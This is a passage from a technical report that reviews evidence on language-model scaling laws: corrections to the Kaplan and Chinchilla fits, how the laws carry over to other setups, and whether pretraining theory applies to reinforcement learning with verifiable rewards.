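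The closeness of the fit also did not reveal that the set-up was faulty. In the reproduction of the 2020 study, the fit between compute and the best model size had an R² of 0.998 on one dataset and 0.999 on the other, where 1 means that every point lies exactly on the line. The corrected set-up did not fit any better, so a forecaster cannot tell from a close fit alone whether the slope is right.

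Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They rewrote the formula from the 2022 study to leave out embeddings, then simulated 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study. The resulting exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 published in 2020. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Without embeddings, the true relation is not a power law, though it looks like one over a limited range of model sizes.

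The two reconciliations disagree on how much each cause matters. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the way of counting, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments it explains less than half. They agree that the exponent is near 0.5 and that decay plays a minor role.

Pearce and Song also compared the exponents relating loss to compute, which matter most for forecasting performance. The 2020 study reported 0.057 before adjusting for batch size, and the 2022 results imply 0.178. Much of this difference arises because the 2020 equation left out the irreducible loss E. With an exponent of 0.178, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

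### An error in the Chinchilla formula

The 2022 study's most useful result for other researchers was its formula, which predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data. But the formula was inconsistent with the study's other two methods. It implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while they implied 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the Chinchilla fit. Without the original data, they extracted 240 of the 400 or more runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. Their fit had clearly different constants and described these points much better than the original fit did. It recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla.

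A lead author on the 2022 study then explained that the team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made their fitting software stop before it reached the best fit. The same mistake made their uncertainty estimate unreliable. They had reported that the exponent for the best model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and their own interval was about 50 times wider. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis with a more exact method of reading charts and found an interval of nearly the same width, centered on about 0.50.

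The correction therefore strengthened the main finding of the 2022 study, since all three methods now give an exponent close to 0.5. What it undermined was the formula's constants, which others had already used in theoretical work and in calculations of cost. The lower rows of this table show what the published and corrected constants predict when put to use:

| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
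| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Loss with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Compute needed for a loss of 1.95 | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute needed for a loss of 1.80 | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Unreachable |

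The two formulas predict nearly the same loss for models well inside the range of the data. At the size of Chinchilla, their predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.95 differ by a factor of six. Only one of the formulas allows a loss of 1.80, and reaching it would take a lot of compute. Even the corrected fit leaves it uncertain whether 1.80 is reachable, because its estimate of E, the lowest achievable loss, has a standard error of 0.03.

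### Forecasts of larger runs

A forecast made before a training run finishes is stronger evidence than a fit to finished runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to models trained with the same methods and "at most 10,000x less compute". It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run, and the final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

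The GPT-4 extrapolation is impressive but of little use to outsiders. OpenAI gave no figure for the error and disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute. A company is also more likely to publish a forecast that worked than one that failed.

The Marin project, which develops language models in the open, made a forecast that is easier to check. Its Delphi models, described in marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and preregistered a forecast of the final loss for the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the largest run.

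An error of 0.2% is small, even by the stricter measure of how much compute would make up the difference. If the corrected Chinchilla formula roughly describes these models, 0.2% of the loss at that scale is about 2% of the reducible loss, which is the improvement a developer would get from roughly 10% more compute. That is a very good forecast for an extrapolation across a factor of 300.

Delphi also shows that keeping a recipe stable takes written rules for changing the settings with scale. Its rules determine a model's shape from its compute budget and its learning rate from the number of training tokens, and the team applied them at every scale. The 2020 study used a fixed warmup and batch size, which was simpler but distorted its results.

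### How much the data determine

Although these forecasts succeeded, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that a good set of small runs often doesn't determine the law. They took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and runs for Meta's Llama 3, and fitted the formula from the 2022 study to each using the standard procedure. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest training compute in each set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed in the compute they predicted was needed to reach the same loss, by a factor of 14 to 146 depending on the set.

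Part of this spread comes from the standard fitting procedure, which tries many starting points and keeps the best result, though a better one may exist. Its fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Better software would not remove the problem, however. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits, both within 1% of the best possible, that differed by a factor of 75 in compute. This can happen because a change in one constant can offset a change in another. A curve with a higher floor and a steeper approach to it can match one with a lower floor and a gentler approach over the whole range of the data, and diverge only beyond it.

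These results conflict less with Delphi's 0.2% than they seem to. The curve is almost flat near the floor, so a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in predicted compute, as in the sixfold gap between the two Chinchilla fits. Predicting the loss of a planned run is therefore much easier than predicting how much compute a given loss will take. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of performance are usually of the harder kind. A successful forecast also doesn't show that the data ruled out other fits, since one fit out of many can be accurate.

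The formula itself is in some doubt, as well as its constants. The 2022 formula has separate terms for model size and data, so extra data lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In the 2020 formula, model size and data interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines this interaction with the separate exponents from 2022. On one full grid of runs, the new formula and the 2022 formula both fit almost perfectly, with R² values of 0.998 and 0.995 respectively. The new formula has about half the error inside the range of the data and a third of the error for larger models, but the two are about equally accurate in forecasts far beyond the data. When they are fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the new formula's error in far forecasts is about a sixth of the 2022 formula's.

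These revisions don't change the broader pattern, which is that loss falls along a smooth, flattening curve well described by a power law with a floor. Independent teams have found this pattern with different text, optimizers and ways of counting, and it has supported accurate forecasts over factors of hundreds or more. The evidence for the constants is much weaker. The estimated exponent relating the best model size to compute fell from 0.73 to 0.5 within two years, and the irreducible loss is estimated from measured losses far above it.

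### The conditions behind the evidence

The measurements cover loss averaged over one distribution of text, which can fall smoothly even when loss on different parts of that distribution follows different curves. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared how fast 255 models, trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, improved on different kinds of text. As compute grew, performance on different academic subjects converged, while the gaps between regional varieties of English shifted according to how many people speak them. The overall curve is therefore not enough to determine the curve for a particular kind of text.

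According to Besiroglu and colleagues, a 2024 study from the Chinese company DeepSeek also found that parameters and data should grow at roughly the same rate, but that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality text. A team that improves its data halfway through a series of runs therefore changes the curve it is trying to measure.

The usual equations also apply only when the training settings are well chosen. For example, they contain terms for model size and data but none for batch size, so the batch size must be chosen well at every scale. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a formula that splits the data into the number of updates and the size of each batch. One earlier formula with a similar aim wrongly implied that the best batch contains a single example. In practice, the best batch size grows with the amount of training data.

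In some parts of the range, the data support the formula poorly or not at all. The reconstructed Chinchilla data include five runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. The formula fits these runs badly, and Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit. Every run in the 2022 study also used less than one full pass of its training text, so the results don't show what happens when developers run short of text and have to repeat it.

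At the upper end of the measured range, Chinchilla and the largest Delphi run used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI has kept the compute behind GPT-4's forecast secret. A chart OpenAI published in 2026 shows the loss of its base models still falling. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the chart's horizontal axis shows dates instead of training compute, so outsiders cannot use it to extend the measured curve.

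## What carried over when the training setup changed

Kaplan and colleagues expected equations like theirs to describe other models that learn to predict data. Since 2020, researchers have changed the data, the architecture, the numerical precision and even the task, and fitted new curves each time. In their results, the form of the equation, the exponent and the constants (including the floor) carried over to different degrees.

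### Images, video and mathematics

The first broad test is now six years old. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on photographs, video, captioned images and computer-generated mathematics problems, with only small changes to settings such as width and depth. In every domain the loss followed a power law plus a constant, so the form carried over. The exponent did not:

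| Training data | Compute exponent | Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% |
| Photographs, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 31% |
| Photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32% |

The first three rows describe the same photographs at different resolutions. Using the 8 × 8 exponent for the 32 × 32 images would predict that a hundredfold increase in compute leaves 42% of the reducible loss, but the curve fitted to the 32 × 32 results gives 63%. In mathematics, the exponent and the floor also varied with the difficulty of the test problems.

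The exponent relating the best model size to compute looked universal. Henighan and colleagues unexpectedly found values between 0.64 and 0.75 in every domain. Kaplan and colleagues had reported a similar value for language, 0.73, which later studies corrected to about 0.5. Those corrections concerned only language, so the image figures could still be right. But agreement between setups is weaker evidence when one laboratory measured all of them in much the same way.

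### Repeated text

The training runs used to fit the Chinchilla formula never repeated text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested what repetition does by training more than 400 models, some for up to 1,500 passes over the same text.

For a few passes, the old formula worked. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. Further repetition was worth less and less, so Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number:

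D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, 4 passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 are worth about 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 passes of fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended using extra compute to increase model size and data equally. Under the new formula, more of it should go to extra passes than to extra parameters. In a test at 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model sized by the new formula had 27% fewer parameters and a lower loss than one sized by the old recommendation.

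In the repaired formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful, yet in some runs, such as those with 44 passes over the data, the loss started to rise midway through training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds a separate penalty for repetition, which is steeper for larger models and smaller datasets. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) attributes the misfit to the Chinchilla formula's use of separate, added terms for model size and data, and proposes a formula that couples them. Its experiments used at most 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million unique tokens.

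Whether loss follows a simple curve when training text is repeated depends on the training recipe as well as the data, so changing the recipe can restore the curve. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a recipe with better regularization, meaning measures that discourage a model from memorising its training text. When models were trained this way on a fixed amount of text, loss fell as a plain power law in the number of parameters.

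### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so developers can add parameters without adding much compute per token.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) extended the power law to routed models by adding a term for the number of experts. The equation fitted 168 models well and predicted that the advantage of routed models over dense ones would shrink with size. The advantage would disappear at 937 billion parameters per token for the best of three ways of choosing experts, and at about 85 billion for the other two. But every run had used 130 billion training tokens, and Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoffs depended heavily on that number.

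Two years later, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied the length of training and the size of the experts in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, and came to the opposite conclusion. By their fit, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and the ratio exceeds 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. The second figure extrapolates far beyond their experiments, since their longest run would have taken only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP even if their largest model had used all of its 3.7 billion parameters on every token.

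In their fits, the compute exponent under the best split between model size and data, αβ/(α + β), is 0.063 for dense models and 0.065 for mixture-of-experts models with experts of a fixed relative size. These are nearly equal, so most of the twentyfold saving comes from the constants. With exponents this small, a twentyfold saving in compute amounts to only about 17% less reducible loss. A theoretical study, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), likewise identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants.

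In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and fitted how much compute mixture-of-experts models save over dense ones at budgets up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They predicted that one design would cut compute by more than a factor of seven at 10²² FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

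The two later studies agree that the advantage grows with compute but disagree on its size. Krajewski and colleagues report a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP, while Tian and colleagues report a 7-fold advantage at a compute budget 100 times larger. They also disagree about whether making experts ever smaller keeps helping. In this case, a law that fitted its own data closely predicted the wrong direction for a trend, because the runs behind it held constant a quantity that developers later changed.

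### Board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied scaling in reinforcement learning rather than prediction. Jones used AlphaZero, in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself, using a search through possible moves. The networks learned Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. As in RLVR, a program can determine the outcome.

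Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and measured them by Elo, a rating system in which the difference between two ratings gives the odds of winning. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, Elo rose in a straight line from a plateau at random play to a plateau at perfect play. On every board, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo along that line, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 18. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

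The slope carried over from one board size to the next, and the rest of the curve shifted by a regular amount. Jones could therefore fit the small boards and predict the curves for larger boards left out of the fit. The prediction error fell quickly as he added more small boards. This is the best example here of using measured setups to predict an unmeasured one.

Hex was an unusually favourable case, though. Its difficulty is set by a single number, the board size, and no similar measure ranks programming, mathematics and office work. The largest board took under three hours to master on one graphics card, and Jones thought the smooth scaling might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

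### Synthetic text and low-precision arithmetic

More recent changes of setup have had similar results. Developers now often train on synthetic text, which is text written by a language model. In experiments with mathematical text, *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) found that the loss followed a modified power law across model sizes, but improvements levelled off near 300 billion tokens.

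Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied mixtures of web pages and rewritten web pages in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They kept the Chinchilla terms for model size and data, with the same exponents for every mixture, and let the loss floor depend on the share of rewritten text. From runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the loss and the best share of rewritten text at 10²² FLOP. The forecast loss was within 1.1% of the actual loss, and the recommended share, 32%, did best of the four they tried. That is a good result, although the Delphi forecast in ordinary pretraining was off by only 0.2% when extrapolating by a factor of 300.

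Low-precision training saves money by storing numbers in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. In 2024, researchers published a scaling law that included a term for precision. When *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) applied it to floating-point formats, the measured losses deviated significantly from its predictions. The paper's replacement law accounts for how each format divides its bits. *Quartet* (2025) reports that different low-precision training methods have different scaling laws even at the same precision, mainly because they differ in how efficiently they use parameters and data.

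### What survived

| Change of setup | Form | Exponent | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, video, mathematics | Held | Varied by a factor of two | Changed |
| Repeated text | Held for a few passes, then needed new terms | Kept from the old formula | New ones for repetition |
| Mixture of experts | Held, with terms for the experts | Nearly unchanged in Krajewski and colleagues' fit | Changed, with large savings in compute |
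| Hex | Straight line in Elo between two plateaus | Same slope on every board | Shifted regularly with board size |
| Rewritten text | Held, with a variable floor | Assumed to be the same | Changed with the mixture |
| Low precision | First law failed on floating-point formats | Unclear | Differed between methods |

The form of the scaling law has the best record of carrying over, but that record probably overstates how well it does. Researchers are more likely to publish a scaling law for a new setup when they find a curve that fits, and several of these forms fit only after someone added terms. If a formula needs new terms for each setup, its earlier versions didn't predict the new results, even though the extended formula describes them.

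The successful forecasts for mixture-of-experts models and rewritten text also relied on smaller runs in the new setup. Nobody derived the exponent for photographs from the one for text, or the value of a fifth pass over the data from single-pass runs. Past changes of setup therefore give good reason to expect some smooth curve in a new setup, but little reason to expect a particular slope.

### Improvements that grow with scale

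Transfer can fail even when the data and task stay the same, because the benefit of a better algorithm may depend on the size of the run. Researchers measure this benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old algorithm needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new one needs. If the two algorithms have the same exponent and floor, the gain is the same at every scale. But if they share a floor and the new exponent b₂ is larger than the old exponent b₁, the gain grows in proportion to C^(b₂/b₁ − 1), where C is the compute used by the new algorithm.

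Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design has a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old exponent is 0.10, these gains imply a new exponent of about 0.111. The new design's reducible loss is only 1% lower at 10²⁰ FLOP, a difference that random variation between runs could easily hide, but 13% lower at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the same trend holds at lower compute, the new design is worse below about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a laboratory that ranked designs at 10¹⁹ FLOP would reject the one that performs better at 10²⁵ FLOP.

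The best-known measurement of this effect comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the older architecture that transformers replaced, with at most 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. By contrast, most later improvements to the transformer gave about the same gain at every scale the researchers tested.

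Their estimates for large runs are much less reliable. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3,360-fold total gain to the innovations since 2012 that they reviewed. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a 6,930-fold gain for the same period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised an earlier version of the paper for "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the difference between two exponents produces a large error in the estimated gain.

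Other work also provides evidence of scale-dependence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* notes that Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, although Tian and Krajewski both found that the gain grows with scale. It also cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but hurt runs with enough compute. In Roberts and colleagues' fit, the best share of rewritten text rises from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the most useful innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, work best at scale.

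Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own software without more compute. He argues that scale-dependence makes past progress look somewhat faster than it would have been with fixed compute. In another invented example, a year's new algorithms give a gain of about 3 at the new model's scale but 2.5 at the old model's scale. He thinks the correction is small because he expects that companies compare algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who chooses a recipe from runs 100,000 times smaller than the final one. Reinforcement learning recipes can also change rank as compute changes, and Forethought found no study that measures how the gain from RLVR depends on scale.

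### How much confidence to carry over

The variation in results between setups can be used to estimate how confident a prediction about a new setup should be. Suppose researchers have measured the compute exponent in five setups, and the results average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04. That spread is realistic. The seven exponents that Henighan and colleagues fitted for images, video and mathematics have a standard deviation of about 0.03. Even for language alone, Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093, compared with 0.154 in the published Chinchilla fit, which used different text and a different tokenizer.

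What should a forecaster expect of a sixth setup that nobody has measured? The best guess is 0.10. The new setup will differ from the average by about 0.04, and the average is itself uncertain by 0.04/√5, or 0.018. Together these give a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.018²), or 0.044. The table compares this with a setup whose own runs give an exponent of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.005:

| | Exponent | Reducible error left after 1,000 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible error |
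|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth setup, unmeasured | 0.056 to 0.144 | 37% to 68% | 120 to 240,000 times |
| Measured setup | 0.095 to 0.105 | 48% to 52% | 740 to 1,500 times |

In both forecasts, the central estimate is that a thousandfold increase leaves half of the reducible error. But the forecast for the unmeasured setup has a range about eight times as wide, and the setup's compute requirement is uncertain by a factor of about 2,000. These ranges cover only one standard error on each side. With only five measured setups, a 95% range for the sixth runs from 22% of the reducible error left to no improvement.

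The calculation assumes that the sixth setup is comparable to the original five and could just as well have been one of them. It must follow the same form, with performance measured in the same way, and there must be no known reason to expect an unusual exponent. Another language or kind of image might qualify. RLVR is harder to defend as comparable, because its data, training signal and usual performance measure all differ from those of the five pretraining setups. If RLVR isn't comparable, the 0.044 is too small by an unknown amount, and the average of 0.10 may be irrelevant. A forecaster can widen the range to allow for this, but can't tell from the five setups how far to widen it.

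A few runs in the new setup help more than additional results from old ones. However many comparable setups were available, the standard error of a prediction for the new setup could not fall below 0.04, the spread between setups. A rough pilot study in the new setup with a standard error of 0.03 would get about twice the weight of the other five setups combined. If the standard error were 0.005, the other five would get only about 1% of the total weight.

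## Whether the causes of the pretraining laws are present in reinforcement learning

Step 2 of the argument for using pretraining's record as evidence about RLVR assumes that the two methods share whatever makes the pretraining law hold. If Norton is right that inductions rest on local facts, the relevant facts are the causes of the power law. Theorists have proposed several causes that each fit part of the evidence, but none has displaced the others.

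### Fitting a smooth function

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed one explanation of the pretraining laws in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They suggested that a network trained on plentiful data is in effect fitting a function on a manifold, which is the set of realistic inputs. A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of independent ways the inputs can vary is the manifold's dimension, d.

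The exponent then follows from geometry. Suppose a network with N parameters divides the manifold into about N regions and fits a flat piece in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, so the width is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece grows with the square of its width, and the reducible loss grows with the square of the error, so the reducible loss is proportional to the fourth power of the width, or N^(−4/d). Doubling the parameters halves the reducible loss if d is 4, but removes only 7% of it if d is 40.

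Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in artificial tasks, in which one network learned to imitate another and they could vary the dimension. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. The relation is hard to check for language because the exponent is unsettled. The parameter exponent of 0.076 from the 2020 OpenAI study implies a dimension of about 53, while the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies 11 or 12. For photographs, the exponent at least changes in the expected direction. Henighan and colleagues found smaller exponents at higher resolutions, where images can vary in more ways.

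*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri and colleagues, 2021) extended the geometric argument to data, since additional examples also fill in the manifold more finely. In a separate case, where the model's size stays fixed while the data keep growing, the loss approaches the best value for that size with an exponent of 1, regardless of the kind of data.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

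*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes a different mechanism. In this model, prediction depends on a huge number of separate skills, such as closing a bracket or knowing a capital city. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. The loss looks smooth because it averages over so many skills.

This produces a power law only if the skill frequencies also follow one. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A network that has learned the n most common skills still fails whenever one of the others is needed, and the combined frequency of those others is proportional to n^(−α). If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).

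Data are less efficient than parameters in this model, because a rare skill needs a large dataset to appear often enough to be learned. If every skill requires the same number of examples, D tokens of text teach a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the data exponent is α/(1 + α). The published fits can test that prediction:

| Study | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Fitted data exponent |
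|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

The theory predicts that the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent, but in two of the three fits it is larger. The published Chinchilla exponents were fairly close to the theory's prediction, but the corrected ones are further from it. The theory does better on an artificial problem that Michaud and colleagues built from many small subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. The network learned individual subtasks suddenly while its average loss fell smoothly. Their evidence that real language models learn this way is suggestive at best.

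This theory has also been tested in reinforcement learning. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* found that the frequencies of board-game positions follow a power law, and that AlphaZero networks reduced their error on common positions first, as the theory predicts. It also found that larger networks played worse in some games where endgame positions were unusually frequent. The larger networks seemed to improve on those positions at the expense of more important early ones. So the mechanism can operate in reinforcement learning without improving performance, because how often a position occurs is a poor guide to how much it matters for winning.

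### Predicting the exponent from text

The 2026 theory by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues starts from measurable properties of text. The correlation between words weakens with distance, roughly as n^(−β) for words n tokens apart (this β is unrelated to the Chinchilla constant). In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides correlations smaller than about D^(−1/2), so a model can learn to use context only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). If the remaining benefit from context longer than n tokens shrinks as n^(−γ), the reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). Both β and γ are measured from the text, so there are no parameters to adjust afterwards. The predictions matched the results of small language models trained on two collections of text. No other theory in this report has passed such a strict test on real language, but this one covers only training limited by data.

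*On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power laws in the loss of transformers trained to predict random walks on graphs, even though the correlations in that data follow no power law. It also found that the exponents changed steadily when transformers were trained on progressively simpler imitations of natural language. A power law in the data may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for a scaling law. This slightly favors step 2, since RLVR might scale smoothly even if its tasks lack the statistical structure of text. But it also means that nobody can yet list the conditions RLVR would have to meet to do so.

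### Data that depend on the model

All of these theories describe a learner trained on a fixed distribution of data. A skill appears equally often in web text whether or not the model has learned it. In RLVR the developers can fix the set of problems, but the model writes the attempts, and each update changes what it writes next. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this dependence of the data on the model as a central cause of instability in deep reinforcement learning, and adds that errors accumulate over training, particularly when rewards are sparse or delayed. Part of that diagnosis concerns methods that learn from their own estimates of future reward, and the usual RLVR algorithms don't learn this way.

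A standard equation shows what the feedback does to a single problem. The replicator equation comes from population biology, and *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) recounts how economists and physicists found that it also describes trial-and-error learning. It states that the logarithm of a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff. Let correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, and let p be the pass rate. The average payoff is then p, so the logarithm of p grows at the rate 1 − p, which gives

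dp/dt = p(1 − p)

The solution is an S-curve in training time. Progress is slow at first because the model rarely produces anything worth reinforcing, speeds up as each success makes further successes more likely, and slows again when few failures are left. This idealisation assumes unlimited attempts and no other problems sharing the weights. If the learner instead follows the plain gradient of its pass rate on a two-way choice, the right-hand side becomes p²(1 − p)² and the start is much slower. Such a learner spends about 83% of the time it takes to raise its pass rate from 0.5% to 90% below a pass rate of 5%.

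In pretraining theories, a skill's frequency in the text determines how quickly a model learns it, and learning the skill does not make it more frequent. In RLVR, learning a skill makes it more frequent in the model's own outputs, and its initial frequency there depends on the starting model. Two laboratories that start from different models could therefore use the same problems and algorithm and still get curves with different shapes.

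The model's attempts can also drift from ordinary language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that optimising a checkable reward permits unlimited drift in the language of a model's reasoning, whereas training on fixed examples does not. In its experiments, the drift appeared specifically on new reasoning tasks, where the desired behaviour could not be elicited from the base model. A theory like Cagnetta's derives an exponent from the statistics of the training text, and those statistics are not stable when the language drifts.

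Training can be predictable even when the data changes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studied 8 language models and 7 algorithms, and found that a single direction of change in each weight matrix accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The weights moved almost linearly along that direction during training. Extrapolating from a short early period gave more than 96% of the final reasoning performance up to 2.5 times faster. This regularity helps predict the rest of a run already under way, but forecasters usually want to predict a larger run that has not started.

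The regularity in reinforcement learning may also have a different source from the one in pretraining. *The Path Not Taken* argues that RLVR works in a different optimisation regime from supervised fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning changes the principal directions of the weight matrices while RLVR largely leaves them alone. Supervised fine-tuning is much like pretraining, since the model learns to reproduce worked examples token by token. If RLVR and pretraining therefore change the network in different ways, the fact that they train the same network is weaker evidence for a shared scaling law than it first appears.

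### What one attempt can teach

Pretraining also gives the model something to learn at every token. To compare that with a pass-or-fail reward, researchers count bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. The result tells the model most when it is hardest to guess. The last column below adds a practical matter, the share of groups of 16 attempts that contain both successes and failures, since the usual algorithm learns only from those.

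| Pass rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Groups of 16 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 0.16% |

The information per attempt varies widely around the average. At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.014, but the model needs about 100 attempts to get one success. At a pass rate of 0.01% and 10,000 tokens per attempt, one success takes about 100 million tokens. A problem the model never solves provides no training signal, whereas in pretraining even the rarest fact provides one whenever it appears in the text.

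*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares these numbers with pretraining. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. Reasoning models of the o1 generation wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For long agent tasks, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, which raises the ratio to around a million or more.

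Ord calls these upper bounds on what a model could learn, and the bound for pretraining is loose. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model of Chinchilla's size has a loss of 1.97 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token, close to Ord's 3 bits. But 1.82 of those 1.97 nats are irreducible, so a better model could remove only about 0.2 bits per token. Counting only those bits reduces the 30,000-fold gap to about 2,000-fold, which is still very large.

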